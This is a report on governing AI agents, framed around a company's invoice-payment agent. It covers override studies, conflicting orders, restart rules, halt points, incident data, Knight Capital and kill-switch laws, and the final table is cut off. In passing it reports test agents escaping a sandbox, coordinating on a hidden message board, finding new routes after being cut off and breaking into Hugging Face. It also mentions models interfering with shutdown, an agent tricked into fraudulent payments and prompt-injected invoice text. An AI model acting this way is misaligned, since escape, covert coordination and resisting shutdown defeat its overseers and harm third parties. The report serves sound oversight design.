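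Vaccaro, Malone and a colleague found much the same in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments (370 effect sizes, according to MIT Sloan). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and combining them helped mainly where people alone did better than the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, so people probably outperform AI on fewer tasks today.

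However, a clerk needs to beat the agent only on the invoices the clerk chooses to override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Who holds the power to override may therefore matter more than how many people hold it.

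People sometimes override good decisions and sometimes let bad ones stand. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the supplied checks, so participants had to read or test it to find the problem. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks they got right and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

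Experience reduces this kind of error but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent, and the least experienced readers' from 80 to 20 percent.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found mostly the opposite error, in which people reject an AI's correct advice. It covers ten datasets and 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and rejected its answer 80 percent of the time if it was wrong.

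The order of events probably explains part of the contrast. People who have already formed a view tend to keep it, while people who receive finished work tend to accept it. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids both habits. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without knowing what the AI advised. In a simulation using the existing judgments, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice.

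The gain came with more wrong acceptances, which matter for payments. The second person sided with a correct AI 71 percent of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47 percent of the time. In 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in 13. The procedure therefore wrongly rejected the AI about 8 fewer times than advised people did, and wrongly accepted it about 4 more times. Giving people advice is the better method if wrongly accepting an answer is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one. The ratio is far higher for an invoice company that could lose $4,200 to a fraudster by wrongly accepting the agent's proposal to pay, or $100 to a late fee by wrongly rejecting it.

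In experiments, people approving an agent's actions allow some they should block and block some they should allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that attempted 11 actions its task required and 7 that went beyond it. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excess actions and about 6 percent of the required ones. Another group, who set rules in advance, blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excess. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, and then said yes when the assistant asked. Yan added some participants to that group without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

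Better displays may not help much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster and felt more confident when an interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

### Conflicting instructions

Two people with authority over an agent can give it conflicting orders. On Monday the treasury manager tells the agent to hold all payments above $2,000 until the end of the month, to save cash. On Tuesday the purchasing manager tells it to pay a $3,600 invoice immediately, because the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries.

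AI providers train many models to rank instructions by their source. The provider's rules usually come first, followed by the deployer's instructions and then the user's requests. Text that the agent reads while working, such as a line in an invoice, has no authority. If a purchasing assistant forwards an invoice with a note to skip the purchase-order check, the owner's standing instruction to do the check takes precedence.

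The ranking doesn't settle the dispute between the two managers, because both speak for the deployer. It also orders people by where their instructions enter the system, regardless of what they are in charge of. The purchasing manager may outrank a treasury clerk and still have no authority over the company's cash.

If the agent follows one of the two orders, it decides the dispute and so exercises real authority that the company never gave it. Following the most recent order also favors whoever speaks last. Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate with several superiors may be able to play them off against each other. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend it, because an employee who wants an invoice paid can go to whichever manager is more likely to agree.

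Another option is to follow the strictest order, as Yan's permission software does when several rules match the same action. This is a sensible default for payments, which are easier to delay than to recover, but making it permanent would give every manager a veto over every payment. The agent should hold the $3,600 and refer the dispute to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, suggests a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence. The suggestion is in its voluntary self-assessment, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). At the invoice company, the chief financial officer could break the tie, then write an exception for critical suppliers so that the dispute doesn't recur every month.

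Orders to stop should be ranked differently from other orders. If a user asks the agent to hold a payment that the owner has told it to make on time, the agent should hold it until someone with authority over the payment has looked at it.

### Restarting the agent

The company should treat a restart like an approval, because it gives the agent back its power to send money. Few people should be able to restart the agent, even though many may pause it.

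The owner in particular shouldn't decide alone. Suppose another day's pause costs $2,000, and let *q* be the probability that the fault is still there and L the loss if it is. Restarting is the better choice when

qL < 2,000

If the agent could lose $200,000 before reaching its daily cap, restarting it is worthwhile for the organization only if *q* is below 1 percent. But the accounts payable manager's budget bears only a tenth of any loss, so the manager would gain from a restart whenever *q* is below 10 percent. The manager is also under pressure from unpaid suppliers, who have been calling all day.

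The control function is more likely to make the opposite mistake and leave the agent off for weeks. The owner and the control function should therefore decide together, with the owner proposing the restart and the control function checking the evidence.

| What someone stopped | Who may lift the halt | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | Someone with authority over that payment | The invoice is genuine and unpaid |
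| All of the agent's payments, for an hour | The overseer | The alarm has an innocent explanation |
| The agent, for the day | The owner and the control function together | The cause, a tested fix, and books that match the bank |
| Every agent in the company | The security lead, with each agent's owner | The same, separately for each agent |

The clerk who paused the agent should hear why it is running again but shouldn't have a veto over the restart. With a veto, one mistaken clerk could keep the agent off indefinitely, and the company would have to restrict who may pause it.

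In aviation, the companies under pressure to resume flights do not decide when a grounded plane is safe to fly. Boeing lost money while the 737 MAX was grounded, but the Federal Aviation Administration decided when it could fly again. The agency lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months. It required new flight-control software and pilot training, and airlines had to make a test flight with each plane before returning it to service.

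Stock exchanges reopen much faster. When the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, US exchanges generally stop trading for 15 minutes and then resume. A timer works there because traders mainly need time to take in the news, but waiting 15 minutes won't fix a faulty agent. A better model for the invoice company is how exchanges reopen a single stock after a pause, with an auction that collects orders and finds a price before normal trading resumes. The company could similarly have the agent prepare all the waiting payments and let staff check them before any reach the bank.

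That check should include the invoices that exposed the fault, to test the fix, and those that staff paid by hand during the pause, to prevent duplicate payments. After a day's pause, 400 invoices are waiting, and an agent that works through them quickly may trip its limit on payments per minute.

The agent also doesn't need all its old permissions on the first day. With a daily cap of $20,000, a remaining fault could cost a tenth as much. The agent would pay only some of the waiting invoices, so suppose that restarting it saves $1,000 a day instead of $2,000. The company can then restart it if *q* is below 1,000/20,000, or 5 percent, and raise the cap as the evidence improves. Restarting with a cap is especially useful when nobody can find the cause of a fault that appeared once and went away.

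Anthropic followed a similar sequence in 2026. In June, a US government directive led it to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. According to Perez, the company trained a classifier to block that method, then restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully sets out when a stopped system may resume, so a company will have to write its own conditions.

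### Recording overrides

An enterprise architect told People Managing People that companies usually record the final decision but often not the disagreement that led to it. If the accounts show only that a clerk paid invoice 4417, nobody can tell that the agent had rejected it. A useful entry would record that the agent rejected the invoice as a duplicate, that the clerk paid the $900 within the clerk's own payment limit, and that the warehouse had confirmed a second delivery. Someone should later add whether the clerk was right.

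These entries show whether the power to override exists in practice. Suppose the reviewer examines 40 invoices a day for 20 working days and overrides none. If the agent gets 2 percent of invoices wrong, it would make about 16 errors in those 800. The probability that it made none is 0.98⁸⁰⁰, or about one in ten million, so the reviewer is almost certainly missing errors or letting them pass.

A low number of overrides is harder to interpret when nobody knows the agent's error rate. Police officers in Spain followed 95 percent of the recommendations from a system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence. They may have had good reason to trust it, or they may have stopped judging for themselves. People can also contribute a lot while rarely overruling the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and two AI systems answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly, compared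 with about three-quarters for the better AI on each team. Only 7.7 percent of the teams' final answers differed from those of both AI systems.

An override log alone can't reveal errors that everyone accepted. Organizations can plant known errors to test whether people catch them. EDPS recommends doing this where it can do no harm, and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. It also recommends reviewing a sample of all decisions, for example 10 percent.

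The log can also show whose overrides help. If one clerk has been right in 45 of 60 overrides and another in 20 of 60, the company has reason to send disputed invoices to the first. The comparison is fair only if the two handle similar cases. Reviewers should also look for patterns in the overrides, such as a clerk who keeps releasing payments to the same supplier. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that in criminal sentencing, a defendant's race, age and employment all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice.

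Requiring clerks to record each override can discourage them from overriding the agent. If overruling the agent means filling in a form and agreeing with it takes one click, a busy clerk will agree. The company can reduce this difference in effort by also asking for a short reason on a random share of approvals. Managers should also avoid holding a high number of overrides against the clerk. EDPS regards a frequent need for intervention as a sign of a badly designed system, which an organization shouldn't put into use until it has dealt with the risks.

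## When the person in charge cannot stop the agent

A company can write down who may pause and restart the invoice agent, but those rules depend on the pause button stopping the payments. Often it stops only part of the system, because the agent runs on equipment belonging to several companies, and the person with authority at one company cannot control the others' equipment.

### Six places to halt an agent

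Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent. In his list, "the program" means the conventional software that carries out the model's requests.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The program's connections to tools and services | The deployer | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
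| The server that runs the program | The deployer or a cloud company | Tool requests already sent; someone can also start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The model provider | The program, with its tool requests already sent |
| The computing hardware | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls govern who may acquire them and not how they run |
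| The power supply | A utility or data center | Everything the agent has set in motion on other systems |

The provider controls both the first and fourth places, but they differ in scale. For the invoice company, the first might mean suspending the company's account, and the fourth might mean taking the model offline for all the provider's customers. A provider is unlikely to take the model offline just because one customer paid an invoice twice.

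*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls whoever has technical control at each level the "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. It also notes that a halt at any level can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting a single chip or a whole data center, and that broad halts disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

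In practice, the invoice company controls the connections to its tools and perhaps the program's server, but it has to ask somebody else for the rest.

### What keeps running after the invoice agent stops

Suppose that at ten in the morning the clerk discovers that a fraudster has tricked the agent into ordering 90 payments of $1,000. Twelve have reached the fraudster's accounts. Another 18 are waiting at the company's bank for the noon payment run, and the bank has scheduled the other 60 for Monday.

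The clerk presses pause, which shuts down the program's server. The agent makes no new payments, but the bank already has the agent's earlier instructions, so it sends 18 payments at noon and 60 on Monday. The pause saves none of the $90,000. If the clerk also gets the bank to cancel the waiting payments, the company keeps $78,000 and has to recover only the $12,000 already sent.

Companies often set up their servers to restart any program that stops unexpectedly, so an engineer who shuts down the agent without turning off automatic restarts may find it running again a minute later.

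The invoice agent may also have started other agents, such as one that reads invoices and another that emails suppliers about missing paperwork. Each runs as a separate program, so the emails continue after the invoice agent stops. The company can avoid this by recording every agent that the invoice agent starts, and by issuing their credentials so that revoking the invoice agent's access also revokes theirs.

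A company has no direct control over agents that belong to someone else. If the invoice agent has placed an order with a supplier's agent, the company can only ask the supplier to cancel it. Reid and colleagues say that a company can act unilaterally only where it governs every agent in the system. Once agents from several organizations share a marketplace, each company depends on the marketplace's rules and on the others' cooperation.

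The company should first stop whatever is hardest to undo. For the invoice agent, that means blocking payments at the bank, then canceling scheduled jobs and automatic restarts, and finally shutting down the helpers and the program. Cutting the power is a poor first choice even if someone can reach the plug. Perez warns that it can corrupt the logs the company needs to work out which payments went through.

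### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's incident study is the best available source on how stops happen and why they sometimes don't. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. He dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

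In 972 of those incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Perez doesn't count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one in which nothing stopped the system.

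The other 241 incidents did involve a stop:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or another government body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Only 13 percent of the stops, and fewer than 3 percent of all the incidents, involved anything like a kill switch. Usually an institution decided to stop the system.

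Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. In 506 of these, the missing piece was legal or institutional authority. In 126, somebody would have had to build the technology. The balance changes sharply with how independently the system acted:

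| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The agentic row matters most to a company deciding who may halt its agents. A company that follows the pattern for AI in general will write a policy giving someone that authority and consider the problem solved. In 30 of the 35 agentic cases, such a policy would not have helped, because the person it named would have had no working control to stop the agent.

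However, only 6 of the 30 cases involve software agents, while 15 involve vehicles and 8 involve robots. A car that doesn't detect a truck in time needs better sensors, whereas a company can often stop a software agent by revoking a key. Six cases are far too few to estimate how often a company like the invoice company has no way to stop its agent, but they are a good reason for the invoice company to check whether it can stop its own.

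The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91 percent of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80 percent, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 percent. Those figures become 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez notes that this scale gives low scores when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He has no agreement rate for the split between missing authority and missing technology. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed the coding of 5.

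The overall result depends heavily on one coding rule, as Perez acknowledges. Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as missing authority, reasoning that the main thing missing is a legal duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in its stated reason for 331 of the 506 cases. If all 331 counted as missing technology instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80 percent to 28 percent. The agentic result depends much less on the rule, because only five of its cases count as missing authority.

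The agentic result has its own weaknesses. Perez did not include the breakdown in the plan he registered before the analysis, and he calls it exploratory. The models agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it, so he settled the contested cases himself. The database also contains only reported incidents. If a clerk pauses an agent before it does any damage, nobody is likely to report the incident, so the true share of faulty systems that someone stops is probably higher than 20 percent.

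### Knight Capital

Conventional software can also act faster than the people in charge can stop it. Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its automated order router made unwanted trades for 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that switched on the new code on the other seven servers switched on the old code there. The old code had once stopped sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest. The server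 therefore kept trading without limit and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails naming the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen lagged behind the trades, didn't display the account's limit, and wasn't connected to the system that sent orders.

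The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned or for guiding staff through a serious incident. While the technology team looked for the cause, Knight kept sending orders to the market. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit did not block any orders. Knight accumulated unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that average pace, a limit connected to the router would have cut off the orders in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it had access to the technology.

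Knight's senior staff had no way to stop trading until they understood the fault, though nothing suggests they lacked the authority. The invoice company should give its clerk a control that blocks all payments from every copy of the agent, so that nobody has to work out first which copy is faulty.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In a technical report that August, OpenAI set out much of the timeline:

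| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant for downloading software |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the activity to a test and advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After the agents' traffic makes the service crash, OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
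| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents gain access to the internet through another weakness in the same service |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and starts to contain it |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, it still didn't know which model was behind it (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI identified the model four days later.

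On June 27, OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop the test, but its staff judged that they didn't need to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to that decision, and OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The halt on July 5 failed for a different reason. OpenAI cut the agents off from one service and repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the agents found another way through within three days of the repairs. This is the risk in the second row of Perez's list, that a program will try another route when it loses one. The staff who investigated in June had seen the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it in early July, so their repairs did not account for it. The agents built a new message board on July 8.

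Perez treats the message board as another place to halt, though his list of six omits it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. If one agent had been stopped, the others would still have had everything it had shared.

During the intrusion, nobody at OpenAI could have ordered a halt, because nobody there knew about it. Hugging Face could stop the intrusion because it controlled the systems under attack. Similarly, the invoice company's bank may be the first to notice a strange run of payments, and it can block them without knowing anything about the agent. The company can help by labeling the agent's payments for the bank and providing a phone number that someone answers at any hour.

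### Checking that a stop order is genuine

Unauthorized people will try to use a control that stops every payment. In Perez's example, an agent that checked people's authority itself gave its administrative privileges to a stranger.

Perez argues that the check on a halt order should confirm who issued it and whether that person may order this particular halt. This check, and the means of carrying out the halt, should work independently of the agent, because in experiments some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

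The invoice company could do this with a small separate program, which might handle an order as follows:

1. The clerk logs in with a company account and selects "pause for the day". The login establishes who is asking.
2. The program looks up the clerk's role in the company's table of halt powers. The clerk may pause this agent but not every agent in the company.
3. It blocks the agent's payments at the bank connection, turns off scheduled jobs and revokes the helpers' credentials.
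4. It sends a harmless test request with the agent's old key, confirms that the bank refuses it, and tells the clerk that the halt has worked.

An order may also come from another computer, such as a monitoring system, in which case a digital signature can replace the login. The monitoring system signs the order with its secret key, and the stop program checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the order, the check fails. Each order should also carry the time and a unique number, because otherwise someone could copy a genuine order and send it again later.

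Stricter checks on halt orders take longer, and the delay is expensive when the fault is real. In the earlier example, a faulty agent sends out $6,000 a minute and a needless halt costs $2,000. A check that adds two minutes therefore costs $12,000 when the fault is real and saves $2,000 when the order is fake. It saves money overall only if fake orders outnumber orders about real faults by more than six to one. An ordinary login is enough for a one-day pause, while a restart is less urgent and can wait for a stronger check.

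The company also needs a way to stop the agent when the login system is down. It could give the agent a bank key that expires every five minutes unless a separate program renews it. If nobody can get a stop order through, staff can turn off the renewals, and the agent will lose access within five minutes, which limits the loss to $30,000. Proposed AI chips that need regular permission to keep running work the same way. Perez cautions that such controls are only as good as the people who decide on renewals and the evidence they have.

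### What to secure from the provider

None of the AI rules Perez surveys requires companies that share a deployment to help one another stop it. He cites the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008, as a warning about relying on goodwill. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez wants an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every party whose help is needed to stop the agent. Until a law requires such a plan, companies have to write it into their contracts.

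For the invoice company, the contract with the agent's provider should cover at least these points:

- A contact who answers at any hour, and a maximum time for suspending the company's access after a verified request.
- A list of the people at the company who may make that request, with phone numbers the provider can call back.
- What happens to queued and scheduled tasks when the provider suspends access.
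- Logs that the agent cannot change, and a deadline for handing them over.
- The same commitments from any cloud company the provider relies on.
- The company's right to test all of this.

Buyers can't assume a product has these features. Perez cites a review of 30 agent products whose developers disclosed almost nothing about how people can oversee or stop the agents. He also describes an internal Microsoft standard that requires the company's teams to document how they would turn a feature off and how long the shutdown would take to reach every user. A customer can ask any provider for the same information before signing.

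The provider may also stop the agent when the company doesn't want it to. After the US government's order in June 2026, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5, according to a news report that Perez cites. A business that depended on the model could have lost it in the middle of a payment run. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations to plan for such shutdowns. The contract can require the provider to give as much notice as the law allows, but the company also needs its own record of completed payments.

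A small company has little power to negotiate with a large AI provider and may have to accept the provider's standard terms. It should then build its main way of halting the agent into its own connection to the bank, where it needs nobody's help. It may also have more success negotiating with the bank, which already cancels payments for customers and has its own reasons to prevent fraud.

### Drills and response times

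A contract that promises a halt within 15 minutes doesn't prove that anyone can deliver one. The company can find out by staging a fault in a test copy of the agent and timing the response. A first drill might go like this, with the cost calculated for a fault that sends out $6,000 a minute:

| Step | Time | Cost if the fault were real |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk sees the alarm | 3 minutes | $18,000 |
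| The clerk finds the stop control and logs in | 2 minutes | $12,000 |
| The stop program sends the order | 1 minute | $6,000 |
| The bank stops accepting the agent's key | 4 minutes | $24,000 |
| Total | 10 minutes | $60,000 |

The bank's response is the slowest step in this drill, so blocking payments in the company's own software while it waits for the bank would help more than training the clerk to move faster. A response as slow as Knight's would save nothing, because the agent would already have reached its daily cap.

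One successful drill is weak evidence that halts will finish on time. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the agent's payments, the company needs about 60 successful drills in a row to be confident that no more than 5 percent of halts would finish late. With one drill every three months, that would take 15 years. A script can test the technical steps every night and complete 60 tests in two months. Testing the human steps requires real people, ideally on the night shift and while the usual expert is on holiday.

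Practice and reminders may help people stop a system much sooner. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man, and more than 20 minutes passed before anyone pressed the stop button. He later died. The transport authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign was the reason, and news of the death may have done as much.

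The company should also write down in advance what staff would otherwise have to find out during an incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident originates, what the least disruptive halt is that will end it, who controls that halt and how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked. For the invoice agent, the answers fit on one page, and staff can run a quick drill to check that the phone numbers are still correct.

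The drill should continue after the agent stops, because suppliers still expect to be paid. If a clerk can process 40 invoices a day by hand, two clerks can handle 80 of the usual 400, and they need to know before the halt which 80 to pay first.

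## Rules that require someone to have the power to stop

So far the invoice company has been free to decide who may stop its agent, but for some kinds of agent the law partly determines this. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and phases in its duties over several years. It covers companies anywhere that put AI systems on the EU market or whose systems produce output used there.

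### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The Act's rules on stopping apply mainly to systems that it classes as high-risk, and they divide the work between provider and deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it. An overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must also describe these measures in the instructions for use.

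Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A company that names a clerk as overseer but makes the clerk ask a manager before stopping the system probably doesn't meet this requirement.

Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to monitor the system as its instructions describe. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator.

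Suppose the invoice company also buys an agent that ranks job applicants. The provider builds the stop control, and the company assigns a trained recruiter to use it. If the recruiter notices that the agent rejects nearly everyone over fifty, the company has to stop using the agent and report the problem.

Article 14(5) concerns approval rather than halting. For remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

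### Which agents count, and from when

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that an AI system can be high-risk either because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III. These areas include hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The agent that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk. The invoice agent very probably isn't, because paying suppliers isn't on the list.

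General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same product can pay invoices or rank applicants. Under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, such an agent counts as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

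A deployer can also become a provider. If the invoice company buys a general office agent and uses it to rank applicants, it has changed the agent's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including responsibility for the stop control. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly told customers not to adapt the system for high-risk uses. Perez objects that this shift in duties can leave responsibility with the party less able to stop the system, since the original provider may still be running the model.

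These duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for those uses is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For products and their safety components, it is August 2, 2028. No deployer yet has a duty under Article 26 to appoint an overseer, but a company that signs a three-year contract for a hiring agent today will have that duty before the contract ends.

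### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The Act does not specify who inside the company orders the halt. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organize its own staff and resources for oversight. The invoice company could give a recruiter, the head of personnel or the compliance team the power to halt its hiring agent, and the Act does not determine whose view prevails if they disagree.

It is also unclear how much evidence a halt requires. "Reason to consider" sets no probability threshold, and Perez calls the trigger self-judging because the regulated company decides whether it has been met. The deployer monitors the system according to the provider's instructions and has no independent way to find risks that the provider missed. If the hiring agent's instructions call for tracking errors but not applicants' ages, the recruiter may never see the pattern.

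The Act sets no conditions for restarting a system and names nobody to approve a restart. It also doesn't define a safe state. Perez observes that the Act fixes the order in which companies notify one another but not the order in which they act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 in the most widespread cases.

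Regulators have no access to the stop control. A national authority can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. A recall can include disabling the system. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

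### Laws elsewhere

Only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

The count of seven out of forty makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because thirteen of the forty are closely similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. If those thirteen were counted as one entry, the count would be seven out of 28. But several of the seven have little to do with a runaway agent. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made.

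Three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation:

| Law | Who can stop the system | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The overseer and the deployer | The deployer has reason to see a risk |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
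| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; state agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |

Korea's law gives outsiders the most direct power, since any central agency can demand that a company activate an emergency shutdown. But companies don't have to build one, because the minister responsible may only recommend it. No agency is in the lead, and Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency.

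Vietnam's law has been in force since March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibility the most complete of any national law he examined. The company must act on a serious incident and notify the authorities, and an agency can step in without first showing that the company failed to act. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authority can also request suspension before any incident if it determines that they risk causing serious harm, regardless of the company's own judgment.

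### Kill switches in financial trading

Perez left out laws on older activities that companies now carry out with AI, such as financial trading. Trading rules are more exact because trading firms have let software act faster than people for decades.

In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they appear to be errors or duplicates. With a narrow exception, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer whose software trades through the broker cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure in which its account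 limit did not block any orders.

The American rule relies on automatic blocks and does not specify who should stop trading manually. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, do address the people involved. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

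The firm's compliance staff must at all times have either direct access to the kill function or direct contact with the people who have it. They must also have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. Exchanges must also have their own kill function, which helps when a firm has lost its connection and can't cancel its own orders.

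The invoice company could adopt most of this. Finance staff could cancel every waiting payment at every bank, and each payment would be recorded with the agent and manager responsible for it. Compliance staff could cancel payments themselves or, at any hour, reach someone who can. If a fault were sending out $6,000 a minute, an alert within five seconds would arrive after about $500 had been lost.

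Trading is easier to halt in one respect, because unexecuted orders wait on known exchanges in a standard format that allows cancellation, whereas no single command cancels everything an AI agent has started. Even the kill function in trading does not reverse completed trades.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance of January 2026 is voluntary and specific to companies that use agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency behind it, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) divides the work inside a company among four groups, with the caveat that every organization is structured differently:

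| Group | Main duties | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
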